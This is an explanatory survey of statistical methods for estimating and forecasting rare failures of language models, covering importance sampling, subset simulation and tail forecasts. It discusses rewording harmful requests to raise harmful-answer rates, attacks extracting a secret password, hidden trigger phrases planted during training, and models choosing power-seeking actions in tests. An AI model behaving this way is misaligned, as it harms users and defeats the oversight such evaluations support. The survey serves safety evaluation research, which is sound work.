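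Results on test prompts are hard to convert into a failure rate for real use. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, failures on the violence prompts rose by 86%, but the real rate rose by only 20%. Williams and colleagues tried to learn the conversion for each category from three earlier models. GPT-5.4 had no failures on the prompts about non-violent crime, so this method gave a forecast of 0.7 cases per 100,000 replies. The real rate was 11.4, and the simulation had predicted 12.0. The simulation's forecasts were better than the converted ones in six of the nine categories.

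Difficult test sets can also make new models look better than they are, because developers build these sets from the failures of older models. OpenAI gives this as the reason GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused fewer harmful requests than GPT-6 Astra on a set of attacks designed to break earlier models. To check that Astra had also improved against unfamiliar attacks, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacking model not used in Astra's training.

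For rare but severe harms, a developer may care less about how often the model currently fails than about whether it can fail at all. Records of ordinary use contain few such failures, and they are a poor guide to what attackers will do, because attackers look for prompts that work. If an attacker publishes a working prompt, thousands of people may send it the next day, even if nobody had sent it before.

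## Rare behaviours: sampling where failures are more likely

If a model fails once in 100,000 answers, a service that handles a billion messages a day will see 10,000 failures a day. An evaluator who runs 10,000 test prompts has a 90% chance of seeing none. For rates this low, she needs an error that is small relative to the rate itself. With $n$ independent samples and a true rate $\mu$, the relative standard error is

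$$\frac{\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)/n}}{\mu} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{n\mu}}.$$

The product $n\mu$ is the number of failures she expects to see. A standard error of a tenth of the rate therefore requires about 100 failures, whatever the rate is. That means 10 million samples if the rate is 1 in 100,000, and 100 billion if it is 1 in a billion. If she only needs a standard error of half the rate, four failures are enough, but that still means 400,000 samples at a rate of 1 in 100,000.

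The name "low-probability estimation" comes from *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024). The paper defines the problem as estimating the probability that a model's output has some yes-or-no property, over a formally specified distribution of inputs, when that probability is too small to estimate by random sampling. Most methods since then sample where failures are more likely, then correct the estimate to account for this. Some change which prompts they try, and others change how they sample answers to a single prompt.

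### Reweighting answers

Importance sampling, which can correct a test set with the wrong mix of prompts, also works for the answers to a single prompt. Fix a prompt $x$. Let $P(o)$ be the probability that the model gives output $o$, and $Q(o)$ the probability that some other model, called the proposal, gives it. Then

$$p(x) = \sum_o Q(o)\,w(o)\,B(o), \qquad w(o) = \frac{P(o)}{Q(o)}.$$

As with prompts, the mean of $w(o)B(o)$ over $n$ outputs from the proposal is an unbiased estimate, as long as the proposal can produce every failure the model can.

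The best proposal would produce only failures, in the same proportions as the model does:

$$Q^*(o) = \frac{P(o)B(o)}{p(x)}.$$

Every sample would then have a weight of exactly $p(x)$, so one sample would give the answer. Evaluators can't write down this proposal without already knowing $p(x)$, but they can try to find a similar one.

How close they get determines the variance, which Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, divide into two parts. Let $r$ be the share of the proposal's outputs that are failures, and let $\chi^2$ measure how much the mix of failures in $Q^*$ differs from the mix that the proposal produces. Then

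$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat p)}{p(x)^2} = \frac{1}{n}\left[\frac{1-r}{r} + \frac{\chi^2}{r}\right].$$

For plain sampling, $r = p(x)$ and $\chi^2 = 0$, which gives the number of samples above. If half of the proposal's outputs are failures and $\chi^2 = 1$, the bracketed term equals 3, and 300 samples give a standard error of a tenth of the failure rate. Plain sampling would need 10 million samples to reach the same relative error at a failure rate of 1 in 100,000.

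It is hard to keep $\chi^2$ small when answers are long. The weight of an answer is the product of the probability ratios of its tokens, so if each of 200 tokens is 2% more likely under the model than under the proposal, the weight is $1.02^{200}$, or about 52.

### Confident underestimates

A proposal that produces plenty of failures can still miss the most common kind. Suppose a model invents a citation in ten of every million answers to one prompt. Nine of those ten credit the invented paper to an invented author, and one credits it to a real author. Half the answers sampled from the proposal cite an invented paper by a real author, but only one in ten million cites an invented paper by an invented author.

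An evaluator who draws 1,000 answers from this proposal will see about 500 failures, nearly always all of the first kind. If the proposal raised the probability of each of these failures by the same factor, each has a weight of two in a million. Her estimate of the failure rate is then one in a million, with a standard error of about 3%, but the true rate is ten times that estimate.

The estimator is still unbiased, because rare, huge overestimates balance the usual underestimates when averaged over all experiments. In about one such experiment in 10,000, an invented author turns up with a weight of 90, and the estimate jumps to 9%. But a single experiment will usually give an underestimate.

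Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, prove exactly when the estimate settles on the true value. For a failure drawn as the model itself would produce it, the weight divided by $p(x)$ must almost always be small compared with $n$. In the example, nine failures in ten have a weight of 90, which gives 9 million after the division, so the evaluator would need far more than 9 million samples. With plain sampling every weight is 1 and the figure is only 100,000, so the proposal does worse than plain sampling. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, had earlier put the required sample size at about $e^{D}$, where $D$ is the average logarithm of the same quantity, which is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between $Q^*$ and $Q$.

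A common safeguard is to draw a share $\lambda$ of the samples from the original model. No weight can then exceed $1/\lambda$, and the variance is at most about $1/\lambda$ times that of plain sampling. This limits the variance but doesn't find the failures that the other samples miss. With $\lambda = 10\%$, about 100 of the 1,000 answers would come from the original model, and they would almost never include an invented author.

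An evaluator who overlooks a region of failures can underestimate the failure rate without seeing any sign of this in the sample. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) proves this for a family of simple cases. For instance, let $X$ have a standard normal distribution, and let failure mean $X \ge 4$ or $X \le -3$. An evaluator who knows only about the upper region might sample from a normal distribution centred on 4. She would report a failure rate of about 0.003% with a small measured error, while the true rate is 0.14%.

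### Tests with known answers

Wu and Hilton tested estimators on very small transformers with one to four layers. The inputs were random tokens from eight distributions, such as English words or pieces of Python code. The "behaviour" was a particular token being the model's top prediction for the next token. Each model always output its top prediction, so all the randomness was in the inputs. Wu and Hilton ran 4.3 billion inputs from each distribution to find the true probabilities, then chose 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimator could run the model only 65,536 times.

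They found that importance sampling over inputs did better than activation extrapolation, which estimates the probability of failure without looking for failures. Activation extrapolation fits a distribution to the model's internal activations and calculates how much of it lies in the region that would produce the target token. The best version splits each of $n$ recorded activations into two parts and recombines the parts in all $n^2$ ways, as if they were independent.

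That result depended partly on how they scored the estimates. Their error measure is infinite for an estimate of zero, so they first adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which an evaluator wouldn't have. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the tests with a measure that allows zeros. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no input that produced the token and gave an estimate of zero. The recombination method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. It did better than Parulekar and Liu's own, less biased method when the score penalized underestimates much more than overestimates, but generally did worse when the score penalized both equally.

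Sometimes searching cannot work. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input that produces a given hash is computationally infeasible, but treating the output as random immediately gives the probability of getting that hash. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) develops this approach for simple networks with random weights, where a calculation that uses no samples is more efficient than random sampling. Trained language models are much harder to analyse this way.

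### Rare answers to a fixed prompt

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, held the prompt fixed and estimated how often a model's answers to it were harmful. To show how much a single answer can miss, they first gave five open models 313 requests from StrongREJECT, a benchmark of requests that a model should refuse. Each model answered every request once by choosing the most likely token at each step, and then 10,000 times with ordinary random sampling.

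| Model | Requests with a harmful answer when asked once | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The last column is sensitive to mistakes by the grader, which was a language model. If a grader wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, a request that never gets a harmful answer still has a 63% chance of at least one flag in 10,000 tries. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such graders make errors but don't correct the counts for them.

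Their proposal distribution is an altered copy of the model that shows the behaviour more often. Three settings control how far it departs from the original: the strength of the alteration, how much of the original's token probabilities to mix in, and the number of tokens after which the original takes over. After that switch, each token has the same probability under the proposal as under the original, so the sample's weight stops changing.

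They choose the settings with the cross-entropy method, which looks for the proposal closest to $Q^*$ in Kullback-Leibler divergence. They draw pilot answers from a random assortment of settings, then pick the settings that maximize

$$\sum_i w(o_i)\,B(o_i)\,\log Q(o_i).$$

This favours a proposal that gives high probability to the failures in the pilot, weighting each failure by how often the original model would produce it. The pilot used a tenth of the requests, and the same settings were then used for all of them.

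The resulting estimates matched those from plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. 500 samples were enough to estimate failure rates of around 1 in 10,000, where 500 plain samples would usually contain no failures. The method also worked for flattery and made-up facts in answers to harmless questions, and it helped most with flattery, which was rarer.

The comparison with plain sampling left out requests for which plain sampling found no failures, so it cannot confirm the lowest estimates, such as a rate of five in a trillion for Phi-4 on one request. The check is also imprecise when plain sampling finds few failures. Ten failures in 10,000 samples, for example, are compatible with any rate from about 0.05% to 0.18%.

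Grading errors also matter more at such low rates. If the grader wrongly flags one ordinary answer with a weight of 2 among 1,000 samples, the estimate rises by 0.2 percentage points. If the true rate is 1 in 100,000, this error makes the estimate about 200 times too high.

Angell and colleagues then had another model reword 309 of the requests, 25 times each, without trying to make harmful answers more likely. Rewording could shift the rate of harmful answers by several orders of magnitude. For one request, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated rate was about one in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the worst rewording. Plain sampling confirmed that the rewordings with the highest estimates quickly produced harmful answers.

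A precise rate for one wording is therefore weak evidence of how the model handles the request in general. If 25 wordings had rates near one in 8 million and one had a rate of 28%, the average over all 26 would be about 1%. An evaluator who tested only the first 25 would estimate a rate near one in 8 million, even with perfect measurements. For this reason, Angell and colleagues use estimates from many prompts to extrapolate to unseen ones.

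Other methods for a fixed prompt can estimate lower rates. Yang and colleagues use as the proposal a copy of the model trained to make an event more likely, with a penalty for drifting from the original. They tested the method on GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma model, using more than 300 events whose probabilities they could establish independently. In the tests with the most reliable reference values, estimates for events rarer than one in 10 million took on average over 800 times less computing than plain sampling, including the computing used for training. The estimates were still rough. With 128 samples on GPT-2, the range containing 95% of repeated estimates typically extended to a factor of 16 from the true probability.

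In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026), Liu, Didier and colleagues sample only from the original model, without a proposal. They periodically shift effort to partly written answers that look more likely to end in failure, judging by the model's internal representations. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) instead edits a whole answer step by step, accepting or rejecting each change. When Yang and colleagues tried this editing approach on events with verified probabilities below about 1 in 100,000, it found no examples.

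### Learning which prompts fail

When the prompts vary, an evaluator can look for the ones the model fails most often. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, did this with school mathematics problems. They turned each problem into a template with slots for names and numbers, which gave about 100,000 versions. A model counted as failing a version if most of its $K$ answers were wrong.

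The failures were very unevenly spread. In one template about juggling balls, 82% of the failures by gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, came from versions where the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. In a template about a recipe, 86% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's failures came from versions that used one part water. The model kept converting cups to teaspoons, which the problem didn't call for.

Kim and colleagues use the cross-entropy method to learn these patterns. They start by drawing every slot uniformly, run a batch of problems, and keep the failures. For slot $i$ and value $v$, the new target probability is the weighted share of failures that have that value:

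$$Q'(z_i = v) = \frac{\sum_{\text{failures}} w\,\mathbf{1}[z_i = v]}{\sum_{\text{failures}} w},$$

where $w$ is the problem's original probability divided by its current one. They move the sampling probabilities a tenth of the way towards this target, draw a new batch, and repeat for ten rounds. At the end they mix in some uniform sampling and compute the importance sampling estimate.

The savings ranged from almost nothing to a factor of 156, and most were between 1.2 and 10. They tended to grow with the number of votes. For Qwen on one template, the saving rose from a factor of 3.7 with four votes to 16.4 with sixteen. Voting removes random errors but not errors that a problem causes every time.

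A short calculation shows why this matters. If prompts have original probabilities $D(x)$ and the evaluator can choose any other distribution, the lowest possible variance is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left[\left(\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\sqrt{p(x)}\right)^2 - \mu^2\right],$$

which she reaches by sampling each prompt in proportion to $D(x)\sqrt{p(x)}$. For the patchy model, which always fails on 1% of prompts and never on the rest, this variance is zero. For the even model, which fails 1% of the time on every prompt, it is the same as for plain sampling, so no choice of prompts can help.

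The cross-entropy method targets $D(x)p(x)$, without the square root. This is ideal only if each prompt either always fails or never fails. If every prompt has some chance of failing, a proposal that matched this target exactly would be no better than plain sampling.

The method also needs some failures in its sample before it can improve the proposal. At a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, a batch of 10,000 problems has a 90% chance of containing none, which leaves the proposal unchanged. Most of the failure rates that Kim and colleagues measured precisely were between 0.01% and a few per cent, well above the 0.001% meant by "five nines" in their title. Their reported savings also come from the best settings among those whose intervals covered the true rate about 99% of the time. They could check coverage because they had computed the true rate separately, but an evaluator facing a new model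 would have to choose settings without that check.

Even so, the estimates distinguished models that would look equal on a normal test. On one template, with 16 votes, Qwen failed on 0.061% of problems and gpt-oss-20b on 0.025%, although both were more than 99.9% accurate.

### Reaching a rare event in stages

Subset simulation writes a small probability as a product of larger ones. It comes from structural engineering, where, as *SCARCE* (2026) notes, engineers have long used it to estimate how likely a structure is to fail. It needs a score that rises on the way to failure. If $F_1, F_2, \dots, F_m$ are increasingly severe events, each contained in the one before, and $F_m$ is the failure itself, then

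$$\Pr(F_m) = \Pr(F_1)\,\Pr(F_2 \mid F_1)\cdots\Pr(F_m \mid F_{m-1}).$$

Suppose an evaluator wants the probability that a random prompt makes a model write at least 20,000 tokens. She runs 200 prompts and sets a threshold that only the longest 10% of answers exceed, say 900 tokens. She then makes small random changes to the 20 prompts that produced those answers, and keeps a changed prompt only if its answer also exceeds 900 tokens. A further acceptance rule keeps the prompts in their original proportions. When she has 200 prompts whose answers exceed 900 tokens, she raises the threshold so that again only the longest 10% exceed it, which might put it at 1,700 tokens, and repeats the process.

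If she passes three thresholds in this way and 40 of the final 200 answers reach 20,000 tokens, her estimate is

$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 \times \frac{40}{200} = 0.0002.$$

Since she reuses the top 20 prompts at each stage, she tests 740 prompts against a threshold, including rejected changes. If the samples in each stage were independent, the relative standard error would be about 39%, and plain sampling would need about 32,000 prompts to match it. The real error is larger because prompts that descend from the same starting point resemble each other. But the number of stages grows only with the logarithm of $1/\mu$, so a rate of one in a billion takes about nine stages of this size.

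Subset simulation can also miss failures without any sign that it has done so. If none of the 20 starting prompts leads towards the most common kind of failure, the later stages may never find it. Arief and colleagues warn of this for both subset simulation and the cross-entropy method. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (2021) shows that failures can be missed even under a helpful assumption about the shape of the failure region. The evaluator also needs a graded score, because a yes-or-no grade doesn't show which passing prompts are closer to failure. A score that ranks near-failures badly will send the search the wrong way.

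*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applies subset simulation to language models with a method called RareTrap. Text has no natural small changes, so the method draws 200 random numbers from a normal distribution and uses the token embeddings of a small separate model to convert them into a 40-token prompt. Small changes to the numbers give related prompts, and every prompt has a definite probability. The paper measures extremely long answers in ten open models and two commercial ones, and endless repetition in the open models only.

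For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the thresholds were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens, and the estimated probability of reaching 20,000 tokens was 0.034% after 3,700 runs. The estimate for GPT-5.4 at its highest effort was 1.3%. Estimates for the open models, with embeddings from the same small model, ranged from 0.13% to 100%.

Eshra and colleagues warn that these probabilities refer to the prompt distribution they constructed and do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use. The choice of small model can also greatly change the result. For Nemotron Nano 9B, the probability of an extremely long answer was 54.5% when they used the model's own embeddings and 0.93% when they used Qwen3-0.6B's. The constructed prompts are also unlike ordinary requests; the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial ones sent to Claude Sonnet 4.6.

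The researchers compared RareTrap with plain sampling in four configurations of model and behaviour. In each one, the average of five RareTrap runs fell within the 95% interval from plain sampling. They claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities that these comparisons cover. They set the open models to give the same answer every time they received the same prompt, but the commercial models' answers were randomly sampled, so a prompt could pass a threshold by chance.

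### Access, randomness and assumptions

| Method | Access needed | What varies | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | Answers | Prompts, answers or both | Independent draws |
| Importance sampling with an altered copy | Model weights | Answers to one prompt | The copy produces every important kind of failure |
| Activation extrapolation | Internal activations | Prompts, with one fixed answer each | Parts of the activations are independent |
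| Cross-entropy method on templates | Answers | Prompts from a template, and answers | Failures concentrate on a few values, and some appear early |
| Subset simulation in RareTrap | Answers | Prompts from a constructed distribution | The score rises on the way to failure |

An outside evaluator of a commercial model can usually see only its answers, so she can't use the altered copy or activation extrapolation. She can still choose her prompts, but to reweight them she must know how likely each one was under the original distribution. These probabilities are known by construction for templates and RareTrap's random numbers, but not for prompts from real use.

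A developer who has the model's weights could draw prompts from real use and estimate the failure rate for each by importance sampling, using answers from an altered copy of the model that fails more often. This would work well if failures were rare answers to common prompts. But if only one prompt in 100,000 led to failures, the developer would have to draw such a prompt before the altered copy could help.

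One way around this is to have a second language model write the prompts, since it can supply their probabilities. Wu and Hilton suggest defining the input distribution this way. For conversations with several turns, Angell and colleagues propose a simulated user, in which case the weights would multiply across all the model's replies. The estimated rate would then apply to the simulated users, so it would miss failures caused by requests the simulator never writes.

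## Forecasting the worst prompts from a small sample

Importance sampling and subset simulation measure rare failures by producing many of them. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) point out that causing severe failures on purpose can itself be dangerous. An evaluator can instead measure how close ordinary test prompts come to causing failures, then extrapolate to the far larger number of prompts that users will send.

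The highest prompt-level rate among $n$ prompts cannot fall as $n$ grows, so the worst prompt in a test of 1,000 usually has a lower rate than the worst of the billion that a service may receive in a day.

The highest of $n$ rates varies from one sample to another, so forecasts aim at a fixed value near it. This is $Q(n)$, the rate that one prompt in $n$ reaches:

$$\Pr_{x \sim D}[p(x) \ge Q(n)] = \frac{1}{n}.$$

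### The Gumbel-tail method

Jones and colleagues forecast $Q(n)$ with what they call the Gumbel-tail method. The evaluator first measures the rate $p$ for each of $m$ test prompts. Even a prompt that the model nearly always refuses has a small positive rate, so a test without a single failure still contains information. She then converts each rate to a score,

$$\psi = -\log(-\log p).$$

A rate of 0.0001 gives a score of −2.22, a rate of 0.5 gives 0.37, and the score grows without limit as the rate approaches 1.

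Next she estimates the survival function $S(\psi)$, the share of prompts with a score above $\psi$. For the $i$-th highest of her $m$ scores, the estimate is about $i/(m+1)$. She takes the ten highest scores and fits a straight line by least squares:

$$\log S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b.$$

The slope $a$ is negative because higher scores are rarer. To find the score that one prompt in $n$ exceeds, she sets $S = 1/n$, which gives $-\log n = a\psi + b$ and therefore

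$$\psi(n) = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}, \qquad Q(n) = e^{-e^{-\psi(n)}}.$$

Jones and colleagues print the first formula with a minus sign before $b$, which doesn't follow from their line.

For example, suppose the top 1% of prompts have rates of at least 0.0001 and the top 0.1% have rates of at least 0.001. The line through these two points has $a = -8.0$ and $b = -22.4$. For $n = 100{,}000$, the line gives a score of −1.36, which corresponds to a rate of about 0.02.

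A quicker way to get the same answer is to note that $-\log p$ falls by a quarter between the two thresholds, from 9.21 to 6.91. Because the line is straight, $-\log p$ falls by another quarter with every further tenfold increase in $n$.

| One prompt in | $-\log p$ | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.21 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 5.18 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 | 3.89 | 2.1% |
| 1 million | 2.91 | 5.4% |
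| 1 billion | 1.23 | 29% |

The evaluator can also read the line in the other direction to forecast what fraction of prompts exceed a given failure rate. In this example, about one prompt in 100 billion would fail at least half the time.

### Why the tail might be straight

Extreme value theory describes the largest values in a sample, much as the central limit theorem describes averages. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, gives its standard result for values above a high threshold $u$. Under broad conditions, the excess over $u$ approximately follows a generalized Pareto distribution:

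$$\Pr(\psi - u > y \mid \psi > u) \approx \left(1 + \frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}.$$

Here $\sigma$ sets the scale and $\xi$ sets the type of tail. If $\xi$ is positive, the tail is heavy and very high scores are comparatively common. If $\xi$ is negative, the scores have a hard upper limit. In the Gumbel case, where $\xi$ approaches zero, the formula becomes $e^{-y/\sigma}$, and its logarithm is a straight line with slope $-1/\sigma$.

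The theory allows all three cases, so the straight line is an assumption. Jones and colleagues support it with an analogy, which they offer as an intuition rather than a proof. When developers train a language model with more computing power, the logarithm of its average loss falls roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of that power. Searching more prompts for the highest rate is also a form of optimization, so $-\log p$, the model's loss on the unwanted answer, might fall in the same way as $n$ grows.

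The forecast is sensitive to the type of tail. In the example, extrapolating from the top 0.1% to the top 0.001% gives a rate of 2.1% if $\xi = 0$. With the same $\sigma$, the rate would be 14% if $\xi = 0.3$ and 0.6% if $\xi = -0.3$.

Telling these cases apart takes a lot of data. Zhou studied the toxicity scores of answers from four open models and calculated that detecting a difference of 0.1 in $\xi$ between two models takes at least 1,570 scores above the threshold from each. If the threshold is the 95th percentile, that means about 31,400 prompts per model. In a pilot with 100 scores above the threshold, adding noise to one model's inputs appeared to raise $\xi$ from 0.69 to 0.97. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank to 0.009. The pilot data had passed a standard test of fit, so such a test is weak evidence that the estimated shape is right.

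The high values of $\xi$ were misleading because toxicity scores cannot exceed 1 and many of the worst answers were close to that limit. After Zhou converted each score $s$ to $\log(s/(1-s))$, which has no upper limit, the estimates of $\xi$ at the 99th percentile were between −0.18 and 0. This gives the Gumbel assumption some indirect support, but the data were scores of single answers, not prompt-level rates.

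### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each question, a Claude model wrote 100,000 prompts meant to draw out the answer, all from the same instruction. A prompt's rate was the probability that the tested model would respond with one particular harmful sentence, which they could compute from the model's token probabilities without sampling. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest rate among 10,000 to 90,000 other prompts. The tested models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models of both.

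The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average.

A log-normal forecast, used as a comparison for the Gumbel-tail method, fits a normal distribution to all the scores $\psi$. Its average error was 2.4 orders of magnitude. Typical prompts largely determine this fit, and increasing the test from 100 to 1,000 prompts reduced the error by only 0.08 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.68 for the Gumbel-tail method.

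The Gumbel-tail forecast was too low 34% of the time and the log-normal forecast 72% of the time. Jones and colleagues consider 50% ideal, but even the exact value of $Q(n)$ would be too low 63% of the time. This is because all $n$ rates stay below it with probability $(1-1/n)^n$, or about 37%. The Gumbel-tail method therefore tends to overestimate.

Schwarzer and Niekum trace part of this error to how the method assigns probabilities to the test scores. It treats the highest of 1,000 scores as a one-in-1,000 event, but on a logarithmic scale the true figure averages about one in 1,800. As a result, the line rises too fast. When the deployment is ten times as large as the test and the tail is exactly straight, the average forecast would be correct for a deployment 2.2 times the real size. Other ways of assigning the probabilities can remove this bias, but not the random error.

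The forecasts were better when the behaviour was already fairly common. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 answers per prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key term. Forecasts for up to 10,000 prompts were off by a typical factor of 1.5, compared with about 3 for reusing the highest rate in the test. They also varied the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to a model) and forecast how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose a misaligned action, such as seeking power, on multiple-choice questions. The average error was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the log-normal forecast. On measures that combined ten questions, the two methods did about equally well.

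Another experiment used the forecasts to decide whether to spend a fixed budget for finding harmful prompts on a cheap model or on an expensive one that writes better prompts. Choosing by forecast was right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that was more often better. When the two options' highest rates differed by more than a factor of 100, choosing by forecast was right 79% of the time.

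None of these tests extrapolated by more than about three orders of magnitude, while going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion takes six.

### Better rates for each prompt

Measuring the probability of one fixed sentence misses every other wording of the same harmful answer. Sampling many answers covers all wordings but adds noise, and the method uses only the highest measured rates, which noise tends to inflate. If every prompt has a true rate of 1% and the evaluator runs 1,000 prompts 100 times each, the ten highest measured rates will be about 4% to 6%. A line fitted to these rates will forecast still higher rates for larger deployments.

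Angell and colleagues can measure low rates more precisely with importance sampling, and they use the results to forecast risks on unseen prompts. Let $F(\tau)$ be the share of prompts with a rate of at most $\tau$. The chance that $n$ independent prompts all stay at or below $\tau$ is $F(\tau)^n$, so

$$\Pr\left[\max_{i \le n} p(x_i) > \tau\right] = 1 - F(\tau)^n.$$

With $F$ estimated from a random 30% of 7,725 reworded harmful requests, the formula closely predicted the worst-case risk in the other 70%. This was an easy test, because the second group was only 2.3 times as large as the first and nearly every original request had wordings in both groups.

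The forecast also uses the observed shares directly, without fitting a tail. If none of about 2,300 test prompts has a rate above $\tau$, the estimate of $F(\tau)$ is 1 and the forecast risk is zero for any number of prompts. But by the rule of three, up to 0.13% of prompts could exceed $\tau$, and a deployment of 10,000 prompts would then almost certainly include one. Angell and colleagues suggest using their rates in the method of Jones and colleagues, which could extrapolate further, but they did not test the combination.

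### Bad prompts missing from the sample

Precise rates don't help if the test lacks the kind of prompt that causes the worst failures. In the earlier example, the line forecasts a rate of 2.1% for the top prompt in 100,000. Suppose one prompt in 100,000 also uses a trick that works 90% of the time. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 99% chance of missing the trick, so the forecast stays at 2.1%. But a deployment of 100,000 prompts has a 63% chance of including it, and the highest rate would then be 90%. A hidden trigger phrase planted during training would have the same effect.

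The evaluator would find no warning in the ten highest scores. Schwarzer and Niekum argue that if scores on common prompts carry little information about scores on rare ones, no forecast based only on common prompts can succeed.

They also found large underestimates on real prompts. They took WildChat prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that a model's answer would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest probability was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts to 2,050, only about eight times as many, was too low by 1.8 orders of magnitude.

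The results may differ from the earlier ones because of the prompts. Jones and colleagues generated all the prompts for a question from one instruction, so a small sample probably contained most of the kinds of prompts in the full set. Real users write more varied prompts.

Forecasts can also be too high. When Schwarzer and Niekum forecast the toxicity of answers in WildChat, the highest scores levelled off near their upper limit while the fitted line kept rising. Prompt-level rates could level off too if, for example, a safety filter kept every prompt's rate below 10%.

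### What ten points can determine

Even if the tail is exactly straight and the test includes every kind of prompt, ten scores determine its slope only roughly. The best possible standard error is about a third of the slope. In the example, changing the rise in score per tenfold increase by a third either way, starting from the top 0.1%, gives these ranges:

| Forecast | Slower rise | Original line | Faster rise |
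|---|---|---|---|
| Highest rate in 100,000 prompts | 0.9% | 2.1% | 4.0% |
| Highest rate in 1 billion prompts | 11% | 29% | 50% |
| Prompts that fail at least half the time | 1 in $10^{15}$ | 1 in $10^{11}$ | 1 in $10^{9}$ |

At a billion prompts a day, the last row is the difference between one such prompt a day and one in nearly 3,000 years.

Using more scores reduces this noise but brings in less extreme prompts, where the tail may have a different slope. Schwarzer and Niekum used the top 50 of 250 scores for some of their experiments because fewer would have given large errors even on a straight tail. An evaluator can refit the line with different numbers of scores to see how much the forecast changes, but should not report only the most convenient fit. When Zhou compared tail shapes at five thresholds, one pair of models appeared to differ at one threshold but not at the neighbouring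 ones.

Subset simulation, which Eshra and colleagues use, avoids extrapolation, but it works only if the evaluator can keep generating related prompts from the prompt distribution.

### When use changes

Jones and colleagues drew test and deployment prompts from the same distribution and did not study what happens when they differ. Even a tiny difference can make the forecast wrong. Replacing two prompts in every million with ones that always fail raises the average failure rate by at most 0.000002, but a sample of a million prompts then has an 86% chance of including one that always fails, which makes the highest rate 100%. Schwarzer and Niekum prove more generally that two distributions can be extremely close in Wasserstein distance and still differ by any amount in their one-in-$n$ scores, if $n$ is large enough.

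If prompts that score above any high threshold are at most $\rho$ times as common in real use as in the test distribution, the evaluator can allow for the difference by forecasting for $\rho n$ prompts instead of $n$. With $\rho = 10$, the forecast for 100,000 prompts in the example rises from 2.1% to 5.4%.

Such a limit may not exist when attackers adapt to the model's refusals, because they may find prompts that the test distribution would never produce. Jones and colleagues suggest continuing to measure the highest rates after release and updating the forecast, which would at least shorten the extrapolation.

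### Training models to be easier to forecast

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that the forecast becomes accurate. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test set and a large simulated deployment, forecast the highest deployment scores from the test set, and adjust the model to reduce the error.

An experiment tested this on a small model instructed to keep a password secret. About 0.3% of the prompts were strong attacks, so a test set of 44 prompts usually contained none and a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. On new passwords, the training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, compared with less than 6 for ordinary safety training on the same prompts.

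An accurate forecast doesn't make a model safe. In one run without a safeguard against raising the scores, the forecast improved while the highest probability of leaking the password rose from 0.11 to over 0.5. The main method therefore blocks changes that would directly raise a prompt's score. A version that keeps the model closer to the original reduced the squared error on the toxic WildChat prompts by a factor of 3.2.

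The training requires scores for deployment-sized sets of prompts, so it reduces testing only if the developer later needs many forecasts from small samples. It also can't prepare a model for kinds of prompts that are missing from the training sets. And because the score covered only the first token of the answer, the model could have learned to leak the password later in the answer. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this in a larger model by sampling 8,064 longer answers. The original model leaked the password in 388 of them, and the trained model in none.

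## What black-box testing cannot certify

Every forecast of the worst prompt depends on an assumption about untested prompts, such as a straight tail. Without such assumptions, an evaluator who only asks questions and grades the answers must test essentially every prompt in a large set to establish that a model never fails on any of them.

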